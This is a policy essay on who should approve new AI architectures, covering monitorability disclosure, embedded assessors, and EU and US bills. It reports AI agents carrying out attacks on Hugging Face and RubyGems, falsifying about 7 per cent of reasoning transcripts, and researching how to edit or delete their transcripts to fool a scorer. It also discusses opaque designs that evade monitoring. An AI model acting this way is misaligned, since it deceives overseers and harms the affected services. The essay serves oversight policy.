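New drugs and aircraft need a regulator's approval, but a company that wants to use a new AI architecture usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. For example, OpenAI alone chose GPT-6 Astra's architecture and then judged that the model's lower monitorability was acceptable.

Supplying evidence about a design is a separate job from deciding whether to admit it, and most of what companies have agreed to so far concerns only the evidence. Outsiders can check the test results a company publishes, but they can't stop it from using the design. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer chooses, or is forced, to hold it back when there are signs of trouble. Disclosure may make a company more willing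 to hold a model back, but only someone with authority over the company can force it to.

### Four possible deciders

The table gives a rough judgement of who could make the decision and how well placed they are.

| Decider | Access to the design | Competence | Speed | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Highest on its own models | Days | None | Its own designs only |
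| Industry body | What members will show to rivals | High, borrowed from members | Months | Weak | Only if members agree to it |
| Outside assessors | What the contract allows | High, but few people | Weeks to months | Fairly good | None at present |
| Government regulator | What the law allows | Still developing | Months to years | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Full, if the law grants it |

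The developer can halt a training run within hours, but it also gains most from a favourable decision, and its expertise doesn't guarantee that it will take precautions. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own report on the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running at the time. An outside reviewer could have asked how those agents were being monitored without understanding the architecture.

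An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could draw on engineers from several companies and spare each company from validating the same tools separately. But companies are unlikely to show a promising design to their rivals. The rivals might also approve it in the hope of similar treatment for their own designs, or delay it to protect their own products. The Forum's advice on architectures is non-binding, so a member that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment.

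Outside assessors are more independent, but they depend on what the developer shows them. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of another Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public one.

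METR had a harder time investigating the Hugging Face attack. Henry recounts that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified, in minor ways, parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

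An admission procedure should require developers to keep models under review in working order and preserve their records. Existing American law is weak on this. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

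Only a government can bind every developer, including unwilling ones. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked Senate leaders for government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. A regulator would still need to know what to test, and legal power would not supply missing methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including its third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

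A regulator would also need money. LawAI describes an earlier draft bill that would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. For comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The most workable arrangement is probably for the developer to supply the evidence, outside assessors to check it and add their own tests, and a regulator to decide whether to admit the architecture. Much of the recent progress has been in checking the evidence.

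### Redwood's proposal for disclosure

In September 2026, Redwood Research published the most detailed plan so far for what companies should disclose about their architectures. Its three parts cover the designs, the evidence about monitorability, and the company's policy.

Under the first part, companies would regularly publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their near-frontier models, and an outside body would verify the figures. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, because public understanding of new designs would otherwise lag behind private research. Ideally, each report would give the greatest depth among models in more than trivial use and the depth of the models that staff use most. Companies would also publish how they calculated the figures.

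Suppose a company reported that its most widely used models were 1.1 times as deep as a public model and that its deepest was 6 times as deep. Outsiders would know that the deepest model existed and could ask what the company planned to do with it, though they would not learn how it worked.

Depth does not fully capture communication between models, so Redwood also wants companies to say whether their agents exchange vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of one another's KV caches. Companies could report how each new method affects what a model can do without written reasoning, either instead of depth or alongside it.

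Verification would not require the outside body to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees could be enough if they could also report false statements to the verifier in confidence. This protects trade secrets, but it depends on employees being willing to speak. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill created a confidential channel for reporting incidents but left out the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft, so an employee could lose their job after reporting a problem. Interviews would also work badly if only a few engineers knew how many times a model loops.

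In the second part, companies would publish their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, ideally including tests in which they try to make a model hide its reasoning. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, judge whether the companies had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would then report to the public, with redactions for intellectual property where appropriate. These reviews would take place about every six months.

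The third part is a published policy on which architectures the company considers suspect, what test results would clear one, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. The company would also publish any changes to the policy.

This policy is the part of the proposal closest to an admission standard, since it commits the company to a test before it sees the results. But the company would both write and apply the standard, so it could set a very lenient one, follow it, and build an unmonitorable model without breaking any promise. Redwood aims to inform the debate about such trade-offs, and the proposal gives nobody outside the company the authority to refuse a design. A regulator could add that authority by approving the policy in advance and admitting only designs that meet it.

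### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its staff's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

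OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could supply much of the evidence for an admission decision. An assessor who works inside a company may hear about a new design while it is still a small experiment, whereas a reviewer who visits for six days sees what is left afterwards. Having four organisations also makes it less likely that they all miss the same problem.

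How much a redaction matters depends on what it removes. If a report leaves out the number of loops but states that a monitor missed 12 per cent of planted sabotage, readers still have the most important result. Without that figure, the report is of little use to them. An admission rule could let companies redact design details but never the outcome of a required test.

Publication delays matter more for admission than for ordinary research. If an assessor found that a monitor failed on a new design but did not publish the finding until 60 days later, the company might already have used the model to build a successor. The assessor could tell a regulator immediately and publish later. The agreements also give assessors no authority to stop a training run.

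Participation may not stay voluntary. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and says legislation should require them at every company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

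### What the EU AI Office receives

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report on monitorability. Constantin notes that the EU's Code of Practice turns this reporting into a filing to the AI Office.

Under the Code's safety chapter, the developer uses this model report to describe the model's architecture and training at a high level and to explain how the model differs from the developer's others on the market. It also describes how it uses the model, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. The developer must justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

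A report with all this in useful detail would give the AI Office much of what a reviewer needs to know, including whether a model on a novel design is helping to build its successor. The Office could also compare reports from several developers and notice a general move towards deeper designs. But the Code does not require the Office's approval before release. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but Europe has no procedure for admitting one. Removing a model is a late check on its architecture, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

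### Three American bills

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which was law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
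|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who does the testing | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluations and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Federal safety standards and a power to block |
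| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Senator's office announced introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues mention no rule on architecture or monitorability in any of the three. They describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. Approval before release would catch a model with an unvetted architecture before customers used it, but the company might already be using it internally.

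The SAFE AI Act comes closest to staged admission. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", and to keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, including research in which an AI system designs its successor without people. A regulator might also argue that meaningful oversight requires a monitorable architecture, but a company could dispute that reading, so an explicit provision would be safer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to take effect.

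The FRONTIER Act began as H.R. 9925, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The July text shows how a bill can affect architecture without mentioning it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The regulator may raise that threshold by regulation, but the text provides no matching power to lower it. If a new architecture achieved the same ability with a third of the computation, a model that once needed 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> and fall outside the rules. The Act could therefore miss the designs that most need review.

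The July bill would also make developers respond to a "critical safety incident", which includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone has to notice the deception first, so a design whose reasoning is hidden could lead to fewer reports.

The rules for the independent verification organisations that would assess the largest developers are more promising. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these organisations. An applicant would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with technical change. A licensed organisation would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete for verifying that a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A short amendment could require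 each licence to list the architectures on which the organisation has validated its methods. A company with a new architecture would then have to wait until a verification organisation could show that its tools worked on that architecture.

### The argument from accountability

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, make a legal argument against opaque designs. They hold that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their models in order to gain capability. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, which they call a conspiracy by OpenAI's agents, and a May attack by other OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems.

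If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company will want to know whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed an instruction or set out to break in. Investigators can look for evidence in the agent's chain of thought, much as they would search human conspirators' messages and notes, but a latent reasoning model might leave only vectors that nobody can interpret. A developer that chooses such a design therefore affects what evidence will exist if its model harms someone, which is a strong reason not to let it make the choice alone.

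Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI show. The law can also depend less on motive. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could let a victim recover losses without proving why the agent acted. But compensation would not reveal how to prevent the next attack, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody able to pay it. Reviewers therefore have a reason to value readable reasoning for accountability, as well as for catching misbehaviour as it happens.

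### Conflicts of interest and trade secrets

A developer that pays its assessor can influence the result without asking for anything improper, since the assessor may hope for another contract. The July FRONTIER Act would let a large developer pay for its annual compliance audit, but neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The Act's licensed verification organisations would have to disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry.

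Assessors would also have something to lose from being lenient. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk reduction, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that was ignored. A similar rule for architectures would reward assessors who put their doubts in writing. It might also make them refuse anything unfamiliar, so a regulator should be able to overrule a refusal not based on evidence.

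Companies also have a conflict of interest when they help write the rules. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it read as though the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Developers should give technical advice on admission tests, but someone else should set the pass mark.

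Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, because a rival could copy a valuable design from a careless filing. An assessor that holds secrets from several companies is also an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident. Assessors can reduce the risk by examining designs on the developer's premises and taking away only results. The July FRONTIER Act would require secure submission of assessment reports and rules to protect trade secrets, and it provides for standards on how companies must justify redactions.

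### Burden of proof and appeals

Staged admission puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have put it on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

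That test would hardly ever stop an architecture, because the harm from an opaque design may appear only several generations later. A regulator could have excellent evidence that monitoring fails on a small looped model and still be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

The July FRONTIER Act uses a different standard, under which risk has been reduced enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This makes sense for a finished product with known uses. If applied to architectures, though, it could admit a design that made oversight much worse, as long as the design was useful enough. A minimum standard for the safety tools would prevent this, but it would sometimes exclude a design that would have done more good than harm.

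Reviewers will make mistakes, so a developer whose architecture is refused needs a way to appeal. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process alongside civil penalties and emergency powers. An appeal could go to experts who took no part in the first decision. They would check whether the reviewers had applied the published test correctly and whether the test suited the design, but they would not change the margin for one applicant. During the appeal, the developer could keep studying small models but could not build a large one.

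Outsiders should have a similar right. If only developers can appeal, reviewers will hear about mistaken refusals but rarely about mistaken admissions. A researcher who finds that a tool gives wrong results on an admitted design should be able to demand a review, and the regulator should have to answer with reasons.

### Letting AI systems help with the review

Human reviewers could not keep up if AI agents submitted every design they produced. In one study, Liu and colleagues' agents produced 63 designs for evaluation. If a full review took three people two weeks, reviewing all 63 would take 378 person-weeks, or more than seven years for one person. A regulator could limit the queue by capping how many designs each developer may submit in a year. Developers would then have to choose their best candidates and would have fewer chances to get a bad one through by luck.

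AI systems could do much of the remaining work, including calculating depth, training matched pairs of small models, running the standard tests and searching for attacks. People can check many of these results without trusting the system that produced them. For example, they can repeat an attack to see whether it works, and an engineer can rerun a depth calculation from the code.

The conclusion that a design is safe is much harder to check, especially if it comes from a model that helped create the design. That model could have hidden aims and favour architectures that conceal reasoning, or it could mean well and overlook the same flaws it missed as a designer. An AI reviewer that could alter the test records might also tamper with them. Henry reports METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face attack extensively researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, because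 they believed a scorer would read them.

A reviewing model should run on an already admitted architecture and have no part in designing the candidate. Ideally, it would come from a different developer. It should be able to read the evidence but not change it, and a second model could check its report for errors.

People also need to measure how often the AI reviewer is wrong. Rechecking a random sample of approved designs is a weak test when serious flaws are rare. If the reviewer approved 940 designs and one had a serious flaw, people who rechecked 50 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of picking that one. Deliberately submitting flawed designs is more informative. If the reviewer caught all 60 flaws in a varied set, people could use the rule of three to estimate that its miss rate for flaws like those was below about 5 per cent, though it could still miss kinds of flaws that nobody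 had thought to plant.

Some decisions should stay with people however accurate AI reviewers become. People should set the tests and margins, choose the planted flaws and keep the original records. They should also make the final decision to admit or withdraw a design, and be able to explain it without relying on the AI system's assurance. If the evidence for a successor's architecture is too complicated for any human reviewer to follow, the design should not be admitted until someone finds a simpler test.
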